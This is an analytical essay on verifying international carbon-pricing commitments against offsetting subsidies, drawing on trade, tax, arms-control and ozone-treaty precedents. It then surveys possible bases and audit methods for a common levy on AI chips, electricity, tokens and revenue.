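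A limit of 90 million tons would be easier to check, partly because the inspector wouldn't need to know why a country's emissions were high. Both countries would be over the limit and would have to buy permits or be in breach. This is hard on the honest country. By Cramton and colleagues' arithmetic, it spends $110 million on cutting emissions in either case, but under the limit it also has to spend $180 million on permits because its economy did well.

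### When a country cheats on a limit

Buying permits from other countries creates a separate danger, which Hovi and Holtsmark quantified. They modelled an agreement like the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but with somewhat tighter national limits. If every country complies, a tax of about €14 per ton and tradeable limits would each cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3.19 billion tons over five years. They then assumed that Japan and Russia break the agreement.

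| Who fails to comply | Total cut under the tax (billion tons) | Total cut under tradeable limits (billion tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Japan, which cuts nothing and buys no permits | 2.79 | 1.62 |
| Japan, which cuts nothing and also sells permits | Not possible | 1.06 |
| Russia, which cuts nothing and sells permits | 2.36 | 1.50 |
| Japan and Russia together | 1.96 | 0 |

Japan was supposed to buy more than a billion permits. When it doesn't, the sellers have permits left over and the price falls from €14 to about €8. Other countries then buy permits instead of cutting their own emissions. If Japan also sells 553 million of its own permits, the price falls to about €5. Under the tax, companies elsewhere pay €14 whatever Japan does.

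These results depend on permit trading. If countries had fixed limits and couldn't trade permits, Japan's failure would lose only the cut that Japan owed. The tax column assumes that every other country charges €14 without offsetting it. In Copeland's model, they all have a reason to offset the tax, and if they did, the figures in the tax column would shrink as well.

Permits also give corrupt rulers something to steal. Nordhaus calculated that if Nigeria received permits equal to its recent emissions, about 25 million tons of carbon a year, and sold them at $40 a ton, it would earn around $1 billion, compared with $600 million from all its non-oil exports in 2000. Weitzman, in *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, shares the worry and considers a carbon tax easier to administer and more transparent than tradeable permits.

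The European Union's carbon market, which up to 31 national regulators have enforced, provides some evidence on how governments police a limit. *Policing carbon markets* reports that 98.8% of installations have complied since 2006, according to official data. The rest should have paid €13 billion in fines, but regulators appear to have collected €2.1 billion, about a sixth. So regulators can be lax about a limit too, even in a group of fairly law-abiding countries. Still, researchers could work out how much the installations owed, which would be much harder for a tax offset by subsidies.

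Hovi and Holtsmark doubt that better detection would solve the problem for either kind of agreement, because a country that expects to have trouble complying will oppose a strict enforcement system, weaken it, or stay out. The countries that accept one are mostly those that would have complied without it. Their example is the EU's common energy tax, which took more than ten years to negotiate and ended with very low minimum rates and a long list of exemptions. If that is typical, governments that intend to subsidise would not agree to Cooper's open books.

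### A 15 percent cut or a $30 price

*Compliance* also argues for prices on the grounds that they measure what a country has done more reliably than limits do. This is largely right for small cuts, even though a price requires two measurements (revenue and emissions) and a limit requires only one.

Suppose a country emits 100 and promises either to cut its emissions by 15 percent or to charge a carbon price of $30, which would have the same effect. Inspectors can be wrong by up to 11 percent about emissions and up to 20 percent about revenue. *Compliance* compares a country that cuts emissions by only 5 percent with one that charges only $20. The first might pass, because inspectors could underestimate its emissions of 95 as 84.6, just below the promised 85. The second fails, because even with both errors in its favour, its price would appear to be $26.97, below the promised $30. *Compliance*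 mistakenly takes 15 percent off emissions at one step instead of 11 and gets $28.24, which is also too low to pass.

A fairer comparison is the least a country can do and still pass if every error favors it. E is its true emissions and p is its true carbon price, and we assume that each $2 increase in the price cuts emissions by one percentage point.

- For the emissions promise, inspectors record 0.89E, and the country passes if this is no more than 85. That allows true emissions of 95.5, so a cut of 4.5 percent is enough. The country has done 30 percent of what it promised.
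- For the price promise, inspectors record 1.2 times the revenue divided by 0.89 times the emissions, which is about 1.35p. The country passes if this is at least $30, so it has to charge $22.25. That is 74 percent of what it promised, and it cuts emissions by 11 percent.

The emissions test performs poorly because its error is proportional to the country's total emissions, while the promised cut is only a fraction of them. An 11 percent error on emissions of 95.5 is 10.5, which is most of a cut of 15. The error in the price is proportional to the price itself, so it can never mask more than about a quarter of the promise.

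Which test is stricter therefore depends on the size of the promised cut. A country that promised a 10 percent cut could emit slightly more than before and still pass the emissions test. A country that promised a 60 percent cut would have to deliver 92 percent of it to pass the emissions test, but only 74 percent to pass the price test. The two tests are equally strict when the promised cut is about 32 percent, and the emissions test is stricter for larger cuts.

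The example also assumes that inspectors know the starting level exactly and only make mistakes later. If a country has always under-reported its coal by 11 percent, inspectors will put its starting emissions at 89 and its target at 75.65. To get a recorded figure of 75.65, the country has to cut its true emissions to 85, as promised. A constant error therefore cancels out, and only under-reporting that gets worse helps the country pass. In the price test, however, the same constant error makes the price look 12 percent too high every year.

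### A subsidy that leaves the price at $30

A government that offsets its tax can go undetected even without measurement errors. Suppose the same country charges the full $30 per ton but pays its firms $20 for every ton they emit, out of another ministry's budget. The firms face an effective price of $10 per ton and cut their emissions by 5 percent, to 95 tons. Carbon revenue is $30 × 95, or $2,850. Inspectors who measure everything perfectly divide $2,850 by 95, get $30 per ton, and find the country in full compliance.

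Inspectors who measured emissions perfectly would find 95 where the country had promised 85. With an error of 11 percent they might miss the difference, but better instruments would fix that. However, even perfect measurements of revenue and emissions would not reveal the subsidy.

Dividing revenue by emissions also reveals some other tricks. If the tax office collects only a fifth of a tax of 50, or the law exempts four-fifths of each ton, the measured price falls to 10. Some exemptions lower the measured price without lowering the tax on an additional ton. A steelworks that emits 3,000 tons, the first 1,000 of them exempt, pays an average of about 33 per ton but would pay the full 50 for one more. The measure misses production subsidies and compensation payments because they never pass through the carbon tax accounts.

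Inspectors can't find the effective carbon price by subtracting every payment a polluter receives, because a fixed sum doesn't lower that price. Subtraction works in the example, where the government pays out $1,900 and ($2,850 − $1,900)/95 gives the correct price of $10. But to know whether to subtract a payment, inspectors would have to find it and then establish how it would change if the firm emitted one more ton. For that they need the scheme's rules, and perhaps also the rules that officials apply in practice.

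An average carbon price can also hide differences between industries. A government could charge motorists a lot and exporters almost nothing. Cramton and colleagues would limit this by requiring a price close to the common one for exports. They add that supporters of tradeable limits can't fairly dismiss carbon prices as unmeasurable, because permits that trade between governments don't guarantee that exporters pay anything. Ensuring fair competition between exporters requires measuring what they pay under either system. This is a fair point about competition, but a limit can still reduce total emissions even if exporters pay nothing.

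### How analysts measure effective carbon prices today

Several organisations already publish figures that go beyond the statutory rate. The OECD calculates the net effective carbon rate, which accounts for fuel taxes and fossil fuel subsidies. This rate would reflect the coal subsidy in Nordhaus's imaginary Germany, if the subsidy made coal cheaper, and the cut in the gasoline tax. It would not reflect a payment for each ton of steel, because steel isn't a fuel.

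The World Bank's total carbon price also combines carbon taxes and permit prices with fuel taxes and subsidies. The Bank estimates much of the fuel component from the gap between a fuel's price to users and its supply cost. If gasoline costs 60 cents a litre to supply and sells for 90, the net tax is 30 cents, and if it sells for 40, the net subsidy is 20 cents. An inspector can use this method without access to the budget. Even if a government hides a subsidy in the accounts of a state oil company, it can't easily hide the price at the pump. As with the OECD's measure, a subsidy for output doesn't change the figure.

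Analysts can also divide a policy's cost by the tons of carbon dioxide it saves and treat the result as an implicit carbon price. Gollier and Tirole cite a 2013 OECD study that found implicit prices from below zero to €800 per ton in electricity, and up to €1,000 in road transport, where biofuels were particularly expensive. Because prices vary so widely, analysts can infer little from a country's average about what any particular firm pays.

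Inspectors with a correct list of charges must still decide how to average them. In *Global Carbon Pricing*, Ian Parry of the IMF proposes weighting each charge by its share of the reductions that an economy-wide price would produce, rather than by the emissions it covers. Suppose a carbon price of $40 applies to power stations and large factories, which produce half of a country's emissions but would make three-quarters of the cuts. Weighted by emissions, it counts as $20, and weighted by reductions, as $30. A tax on electricity use, by contrast, counts for less when weighted by reductions. Power generation may account for 40 percent of emissions, while lower demand for electricity would provide only 10 percent of the reductions. An electricity tax equivalent to $30 per ton would then count as $12 by emissions and $3 by reductions. If inspectors used the simpler emissions weights, a government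 could therefore improve its score by taxing electricity without reducing emissions much.

The European Union has had to turn such ideas into law. Since January 2026 its border charge has applied to the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel, cement and aluminium. An importer can deduct the carbon price that the producer actually paid abroad, minus any rebate or other compensation. If the foreign tax were 50 per ton with a rebate of 40, the importer could deduct 10 per ton.

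This puts the burden of proof on the importer. An importer who can't document the payment doesn't get the deduction, so European officials don't have to search a foreign budget for evidence that a country has offset its tax. But the importer, the foreign producer and the foreign government all do better if nobody mentions the rebate. And a foreign government subsidy paid per ton of steel, with no reference to carbon, is much harder to classify as compensation for a carbon price than a refund of the tax is.

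Weitzman reports that Cooper later suggested something similar for trade in general. If a government failed to charge the agreed carbon price, other countries would treat this as a subsidy and could impose duties on its goods under existing WTO rules. *Compliance* also predicts that WTO procedures will be useful against export subsidies, which it describes as the most tempting kind. In Copeland's model, though, a country has the clearest interest in subsidising industries that compete with imports or sell only at home. Other countries cannot impose duties on goods that are never exported, such as cement that a country makes and uses itself.

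## What earlier agreements show about checking money and checking objects

Trade negotiators encountered offsetting long before climate economists did. A government that has promised to cut its tariff on steel can still protect its steelworks with import quotas, burdensome safety standards or subsidies. No large group of rival countries has run a common carbon tax, so the best evidence of what governments do after such a promise comes from tariff agreements and other agreements about money. Agreements about missiles and chemicals give some idea of whether physical things are easier to check.

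### What governments did after cutting tariffs

The main trading countries cut their industrial tariffs by roughly a third in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967. In 1984, Edward Ray and Howard Marvel reviewed the results in the United States, Japan, Canada and the European Community, and concluded that barriers outside the agreement had offset much of the liberalisation. But industries might have won some of those barriers without the tariff cuts, so the finding doesn't prove that the cuts caused them.

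The two studies that Copeland cited tried to test the link. Gawande's *Trade Barriers as Outcomes from Two-Stage Games* (1999) examined theoretical models of how governments choose between kinds of trade barrier, including one that Copeland published in 1990. It compared the models' predictions with actual non-tariff barriers between the United States and nine other developed countries. Gawande called the results a "first round" of systematic evidence that suggested directions for further theory, but they do not show how much protection came back.

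Limão and Tovar (2011), in *Policy choice*, studied Turkey, which had committed to lower tariffs through the WTO and a customs union with the European Union. These commitments made non-tariff barriers more likely and more restrictive, but the new barriers offset only part of the tariff cut.

This supports Copeland's prediction that governments offset, though not necessarily his explanation. In Limão and Tovar's model, a government protects an industry because a lobby wants it to, and it signs the trade agreement partly to improve its bargaining position against the lobby. In Copeland's model, the government would offset even without lobbies. Turkey's partial offset may also be a poor guide to what would happen with a tax, because cash replaces a tax cut much more closely than an import quota or a safety standard replaces a tariff.

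Europe's oilseed subsidies were closer to a pure fiscal offset. In 1962 the European Economic Community promised to charge no tariff on soybeans and other oilseeds. It kept that promise but later paid European processors to buy seeds grown in the Community. In 1990 a trade panel agreed with the United States that the subsidies had taken away what American farmers gained from the zero tariff. Europe settled only in late 1992, after the United States threatened heavy duties on white wine and other goods. The subsidies were easy to find because they were in the Community's published farm rules.

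In trade, a government has no reason to replace a tariff with a subsidy if it has committed to keeping its market as open as the tariff cut made it. Copeland shows that the same principle works for carbon if each country makes a similar commitment about its use of the atmosphere. He thinks such a commitment would be hard to enforce. A panel judging a complaint would again have to work out how much the country would have emitted under a tax it did not offset.

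### Subsidy reports that never arrive

WTO members must regularly report their subsidies to each other. The latest full reports were due on June 30, 2025. Sixteen months later, 73 members had filed and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share that filed fell from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025, even though a member with no subsidies only has to say so.

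Much of this is probably due to weak administration rather than concealment. China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea have all filed. At a committee meeting in October 2026, eight members acknowledged that some governments lack capacity or have trouble coordinating at home. The WTO offers help, but only nine of the 33 governments invited to a session in November 2026 had said they would come.

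A government that reports its subsidies can still leave some out. In October 2011 the United States gave the WTO a list of nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes that China had not reported. This shows that a determined rival can find unreported subsidies, at least when local governments publish the rules. But the process is slow, and in October 2026 the WTO committee was still reviewing a report that Russia had filed for 2019.

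The WTO's reporting record may be worse than an AI agreement's would be, because a WTO member that doesn't report faces almost no consequences. Negotiators of an AI agreement could include penalties for missing reports, but they would first have to persuade governments to accept penalties they have not accepted in trade.

### A tax agreement that measures the effective rate

The global minimum tax goes further than a rule about tariffs because it sets a floor under the effective tax rate companies pay. The floor is 15% in each country and applies to multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Tax offices calculate the effective rate by dividing the tax a group pays in a country by its profit there, after various adjustments. If the rate is below 15%, a government collects the difference as a top-up tax.

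The country where the profit arises can collect this top-up itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A government that undertaxes a company may therefore lose revenue without lowering the company's total tax. This improves on an agreement that relies on inspectors and complaints.

The rules are weak in how they treat money that goes back to the company. If a company owes too little tax to use a refundable tax credit, the government pays the credit out in cash. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains that the rules count a refundable credit that meets certain conditions as extra income, not as a reduction in tax. They treat ordinary government grants in much the same way.

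Suppose a company earns 1,000 and owes 150 in tax, and a government wants to give it 50 back. The table omits a deduction that the rules allow for wages and physical assets.

| How the government returns the 50 | Income counted | Tax counted | Measured rate | Top-up tax | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax credit | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 50 | 0 |
| Refundable credit or grant | 1,050 | 150 | 14.3% | 7.5 | 42.5 |
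| Incentive allowed since 2026, with a cap of 33 | 1,000 | 133 | 13.3% | 17 | 33 |

The government pays out 50 in every row, but the top-up tax takes all of it in one case and less than a sixth in another. A government could also offset the whole tax by paying the company a grant of 176 and charging 15% on the resulting income of 1,176, which comes to 176. The company would still have its original 1,000, and its measured rate would be 15%.

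Governments noticed this, and KPMG (2026), another accounting firm, reports that some turned tax deductions into grants, made research credits refundable or shortened the time companies wait for a refund. Singapore announced a refundable investment credit in the same budget as its 15% top-up tax. Ireland raised its research credit from 25% to 30% of spending in 2024, and its finance ministry said that this would preserve the credit's value for companies that now faced the 15% rate. After a 15% reduction, the 30% credit is worth 25.5% of spending, close to the earlier 25%.

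Vietnam was more open about its intentions. Nguyen and Dung (2023), in *Vietnam to help offset losses from Global Minimum Tax*, reported that its prime minister promised foreign companies support to offset the minimum tax, including help with land, research costs and workers' housing. He added that the support would respect international commitments. The Investor's *Vietnam finance ministry mulls incentives to offset global minimum tax* (2024) reported that the tax was expected to raise nearly $600 million a year from 122 foreign companies. At the end of 2024 Vietnam created an investment support fund, partly financed by this revenue.

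The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, home of the drug companies Roche and Novartis, did something similar. In May 2025 its voters approved 150 to 500 million francs a year in support for companies, which the canton planned to finance from its extra corporate tax revenue.

The minimum tax has a rule against giving the money back. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the negotiations, warned Vietnam that its top-up tax would no longer count if subsidies directly compensated companies for it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fiscal Subsidies Aspirers Beware of the No Benefit Requirement in Pillar Two*. Other countries could then charge the same companies again. The threat is serious, but somebody has to decide whether a research grant is compensation or ordinary industrial policy. KPMG reports that negotiators were still working on guidance about such benefits in April 2026,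 more than two years after the first countries began to charge the tax.

Meanwhile the rules have become looser. In January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations agreed to a new package (OECD, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, 2026). It lets a company count certain tax incentives as tax it has paid. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* calls this a fundamental departure from the earlier approach, which favoured refundable credits.

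Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), an incentive qualifies if it is generally available and depends on what a company spends or on how many physical goods it produces. The incentives a company can count are capped at 5.5% of its payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets in the country, whichever is larger. A company with a payroll of 400 and depreciation of 600 can count incentives of up to 33, as in the table. A company can instead choose a cap of 1% of the value of its physical assets.

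The package also exempts multinationals whose home country has a suitable tax system from top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits made elsewhere. They still pay any top-up tax that a country charges on profits made there. When the package came out, only the United States qualified, according to the accounting firm RSM (2026). The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) says the purpose was to let the minimum tax coexist with the American system. The countries have promised to review the effects by 2029.

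For an AI levy, the exemption is at least as worrying as the credits. Governments agreed on the minimum tax in October 2021, and a little over four years later the home country of many of the largest taxpayers had won special treatment.

The comparison is limited because the minimum tax depends on a company's average tax on profits, whereas a levy on chips is supposed to raise the price of each additional chip. A research credit that returns profit tax doesn't necessarily make chips cheaper. Still, the agreement was meant to stop countries from using low taxes to compete for companies, and they can compete just as well with grants.

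### Apple's tax bill in Ireland

Ireland's treatment of Apple shows how far a company's effective tax rate can fall without a change in the law. Ireland taxed trading profits at 12.5%. According to the European Commission, which enforces state aid rules in the European Union, one Apple subsidiary in Ireland made about €16 billion in profit in 2011, but only about €50 million of that was taxable there. The subsidiary paid less than €10 million in tax, about 0.05% of its profit. At 12.5% of the full profit, it would have paid €2 billion.

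Two rulings by the Irish tax authority, in 1991 and 2007, had made this possible by letting Apple assign nearly all the profit to a "head office" that had no employees or premises and was not taxable in any country. The 12.5% rate was public, but the rulings were confidential.

The arrangement came to public attention through a US Senate subcommittee's examination of Apple's taxes in May 2013. The Commission asked Ireland about the rulings the following month, and in August 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. A court annulled the order in 2020, and a higher court restored it in September 2024, 33 years after the first tax ruling and 11 years after the Commission's first question. The order covered tax from 2003 onwards because the Commission could go back only ten years from that question.

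Ireland fought the order alongside Apple, spending eight years in court to avoid collecting €13 billion. Nordhaus had argued that the revenue gives governments a reason to pursue companies that evade a tax, but Ireland presumably thought its reputation among foreign investors was worth more.

EU members had never agreed on a rate for company profits, so the case isn't an example of a country breaking a tax agreement. Nobody was looking for most of the 22 years, so that figure isn't a fair estimate of how long detection must take. But the Commission could demand documents and order repayment, and it still took three years to get from its first question to its decision. Rivals such as the United States and China would be unlikely to give any inspector those powers over each other.

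### Military budgets

Governments have also tried to limit spending directly. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to poor countries. The other four did not accept the proposal. The published Soviet military budget was a single figure that few Western analysts believed, so a 10% cut in it would have been little evidence of a cut in actual spending.

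UN experts spent the following years trying to make budgets comparable, and in 1980 the UN introduced a standard form for reporting them. The Soviet Union did not fill it in until the cold war was ending. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev put the country's defence budget at 77.3 billion rubles, when the official figure had been about 20 billion.

Even without secrecy, Soviet accounts would not have been comparable with American ones, because the Soviet state set the price of a tank and paid its conscripts almost nothing. The CIA therefore estimated what Soviet forces would have cost in the United States. As a result, a pay rise for American soldiers increased the estimate of Soviet spending.

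The CIA also estimated Soviet military spending in rubles, and in 1976 it roughly doubled those estimates. It did so mostly because it had learned that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought, so each weapon cost more. Its count of the weapons had been fairly good, even though its spending estimates were off by a factor of two.

Today's AI companies are easier to study than Soviet tank factories were, because most buy chips at market prices and many publish audited accounts. The comparison with Soviet factories fits best where a state owns the electricity company, the bank and the land, and can charge a favoured developer whatever it likes for power, loans and land.

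### Missile launchers

Missiles were also hard to count before there were satellites. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, using better satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers.

Missile silos are easy to count because they take a long time to build, can't move, and need roads and fences that show up in photographs. Submarines are harder to follow at sea, but they are built in a small number of shipyards, where analysts can count their missile tubes. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on being able to count launchers this way in their interim agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers for five years. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. Each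 side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to observe.

The same two rivals that could not agree on how to compare their budgets did agree on limiting launchers, partly because neither had to believe the other's paperwork. But they chose launchers largely because they could count them, and neither side feared the launchers themselves. The United States replaced 550 of its older missiles with new ones that carried up to three warheads each, which could add 1,100 warheads without adding a silo.

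Warheads are small, and satellites cannot photograph them inside bunkers. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed. Later treaties dealt with the difficulty of counting warheads partly by assigning a number of them to each type of missile, and partly by letting inspectors look at selected missiles, which required far more cooperation than satellite monitoring.

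Whole missiles could also go missing. A 1987 treaty required the two countries to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and American inspectors watched the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had not mentioned these missiles in the negotiations. It had quietly supplied them before the treaty was signed, so watching the factory gate could not have revealed them.

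Finding a violation did not always end it quickly either. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a missile defence treaty prohibited one. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The two sides disputed the radar's purpose, but nobody could deny that it existed.

AI chips are harder to check than missile silos but easier to check than warheads. A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite, but a photograph of its roof doesn't show how many chips are inside, and a chip is much easier to move than a missile.

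### An illegal gas in the air

CFC-11 damages the ozone layer, and factories used it mainly to make insulating foam. Countries agreed to stop producing it under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, with a final deadline of 2010. Governments report their production, but researchers can also check the total independently by measuring the gas in the air.

CFC-11 has no natural source and lasts for about 50 years in the atmosphere. Researchers know roughly how much breaks down each year, so if the concentration falls more slowly than expected, somebody must be releasing more. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in May 2018 that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

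The global figure showed that somebody was probably making CFC-11, but not who. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and in July 2018 it reported that 18 of them, in ten provinces, had admitted using CFC-11. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues published measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. They traced the gas to its source with wind models and found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

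China tightened its enforcement, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018. This was an impressive result for monitoring that relied on a few instruments and a lot of calculation. It was also much faster than the Apple case. The rise in emissions was published about six years after it began, and emissions were falling sharply roughly a year later.

There is no good evidence that the Chinese government ordered the production. Companies seem to have used CFC-11 because it was cheaper, which makes this a case of lax enforcement or evasion. A government hiding a strategic programme would probably take more care and be less willing to stop when foreigners complained.

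The researchers also measured emissions, not production. Much of the gas stays trapped in foam and leaks out over decades, so the factories may have made considerably more than researchers detected in the air. Researchers traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, which may leave a large part without a known source.

An AI chip releases no distinctive gas that drifts across a border, so nobody could take a similar measurement of the world's computing power. Even for CFC-11, the researchers needed some luck, because their stations happened to be downwind of Shandong. Many other industrial regions had no station close enough to trace emissions to their source.

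## What an AI levy could be charged on and how it would be collected

Governments that wanted a common levy on AI would first have to agree on what to tax. Ramzanali lists 34 options for the United States alone, ten of which fall on data centres and two on chips. The options closest to AI are charges on chip sales, hours of chip use, data-centre electricity, tokens, and the revenue of AI companies.

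### Mostly for revenue

Several of these already have backers in American politics. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes plans by four members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes a token tax that Tom Steyer proposed while running for governor of California.

| Levy | Base and rate | What the money is for |
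|---|---|---|
| Virginia (in force) | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour used by data centres | The state's general budget |
| Salinas bill | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, for data centres over 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Wyden plan | Receipts of data-centre operators | Mainly workers whom AI displaces |
| Casar bill | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Creating jobs |
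| Sanders bill | Half the stock of large AI companies, once | A public fund for Americans |
| Steyer plan | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data | A state investment fund |

None of these purposes is to make a catastrophe less likely. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, do count catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others, but they call estimates of it inherently speculative, which makes it hard to derive a tax rate from them. They think the right tax base depends on the harm. A tax on purchases may work best if the harm grows with use, but if merely training a large model causes the harm, the tax should fall close to the training.

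Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend nearly the opposite, because their aim is to raise revenue. They would tax AI services when consumers buy them, exempt businesses, and leave chips and data centres untaxed for now. They argue that taxing an input pushes firms into costlier ways of working. For example, if a drug company can do some research with computing that costs 100 or laboratory work that costs 105, a 10% tax on computing makes it choose the laboratory. This wastes 5 and raises no revenue, whereas a tax on the drug could raise revenue without affecting how the company does its research.

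This argument assumes that the computing harms nobody else. If it caused 20 of harm to other people, the laboratory would be the better choice and the tax would have worked. An exemption for businesses and AI developers therefore makes sense in a tax meant to raise revenue, but it would defeat most of the purpose of a levy on dangerous development.

In the working paper behind their article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider taxing computing power later, if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest what they earn. The purpose of the tax would still be to pay for human consumption. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to this year, so a β of 0.96 gives a rate of 4%.

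### Chips at sale

A chip tax could fall on the importer, the exporter or the data-centre operator that buys the chips. The tax office would work from invoices and customs declarations, and it would deal with few sellers. But the tax would not apply to chips that companies already own. Because it would be due only once, it would also give companies no reason to run their chips less after paying it.

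A percentage tax would also favour companies that design their own chips. Google designs its own and pays manufacturers to make them, so it avoids Nvidia's prices. Suppose an Nvidia chip sells for $30,000 and Google can have an equally fast one made for $10,000. A 10% tax would be $3,000 on the first and $1,000 on the second. A fixed charge per H100-equivalent would be the same for both chips, and the tax office wouldn't need to know their prices.

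The law would still have to define an AI chip. If it used a performance threshold, manufacturers could design chips that fall just below it, as Nvidia did for Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports in 2022.

### Hours of chip use

A tax on chip-hours would discourage using chips as well as buying them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could calculate what they owe from their billing records. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that the largest of these companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one.

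When a company runs its own models on its own chips, nobody is billed for the computing, so there is no price to tax. The levy could instead be a fixed charge per hour of chip use, but someone would have to count the hours. The tax office could ask for the company's internal logs, which the company writes itself, or it could assume a rate of use. If a company owns 100,000 chips and the office assumes that they run 80% of the time, they run for about 700 million hours a year, and a charge of 5 cents an hour would come to about $35 million. The company would owe that sum even if it switched the chips off, so the charge would in effect be a yearly tax on owning them.

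Governments could instead tax the number of computing operations (FLOP). Irwin and colleagues accept that this may be easier to audit than a tax on tokens, but they prefer tokens as a measure of the work AI takes over from people. If a company learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, its FLOP tax halves even though the output replaces as much human work as before. A levy aimed at risk would have a similar problem, since a model that needs half the computing isn't necessarily half as dangerous.

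### Data-centre electricity

Virginia's tax needed little new administration. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the power company adds the tax to the data centre's monthly bill as a separate line. If several companies share a building, whoever is responsible for the electricity account owes the tax. Operators that generate their own power report their use every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which checks it with the utility regulator. These operators pay the regulator directly. This is probably the weakest part of the system, because the taxpayer supplies the figures.

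The law also refunds all revenue above $600 million to operators in proportion to what each paid. If data centres used 110 billion kilowatt-hours, the tax would raise $1.21 billion and the state would return about half. An additional kilowatt-hour would then cost a small operator about 0.55 cents in tax after the refund, even though the industry's total after refunds would stay at $600 million.

Electricity meters don't show how much power is used for AI rather than other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine's electricity counts as AI use, since people's searches produce data for training models. Virginia avoids the question by taxing data centres with at least a megawatt of power equipment, except those that mainly provide internet access or communications. It therefore taxes a bank's servers at the same rate as an AI developer's chips. Leddy reports that Representative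 Andrea Salinas expects her similar federal tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Much of that electricity would be used for ordinary computing.

At these rates, the taxes would hardly affect AI development. Suppose a chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. Virginia's tax adds about 1.5 cents an hour, less than 1 percent of the rental price. To add 20 percent, the state would have to charge about 29 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the bank would have to pay that rate too. The tax per operation also falls whenever manufacturers make chips more energy-efficient.

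### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on what AI companies charge for tokens. They would exempt business customers, as would Korinek and Lockwood. Steyer's campaign, by contrast, told Bloomberg Government that his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and spare consumers. Governments could therefore agree on a common token tax but disagree about who should pay it.

AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the economist who leads the American Action Forum think tank, seems too pessimistic when he doubts that a tax office could identify one token. But he is right that a token isn't a standard unit. Irwin and colleagues explain that the count for the same sentence depends on the language and on the program that splits the text into tokens. A fixed charge per token would therefore tax some languages more than others. A levy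 set as a percentage of the customer's bill avoids that problem, but it raises nothing from a free chatbot.

A company could also lie about the count. It could split the same text into fewer tokens for the tax office than for the customer, or leave out "reasoning" tokens, which a model produces before its answer and which users often can't see. Irwin and colleagues propose an audit with three stages, each of which the auditors would use if the one before it failed:

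- The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own log of tokens, and the tax office compares this with what the developer reports.
- An independent commission publishes the average number of tokens per request for each kind of model, and the tax office charges for that number if a company reports suspiciously few. Suppose the average is 800 and a company reports 100 million requests but only 40 billion tokens. The office would charge it for 80 billion.
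- The developer has to show auditors how the model generates its output, so that they can count the tokens directly.

Irwin and colleagues say that only the last of these would work today, and they would use it only as a last resort because it exposes trade secrets. For the others, they suggest research on hidden marks in a model's text, estimating unseen reasoning from questions and answers, and secure areas of a chip that could confirm a count.

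The cloud company is a doubtful auditor because it earns money from the developer it is supposed to check, and sometimes the two are the same company. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined company, which would then be auditing itself. A business customer's bill might be a better check. If a company reports a higher count to its customers than to the tax office, the two records will disagree, and the customers have no reason to hide their bills.

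### Company revenue

Revenue is easier to audit because companies already keep accounts. A levy on revenue would also reach companies that make no profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable.

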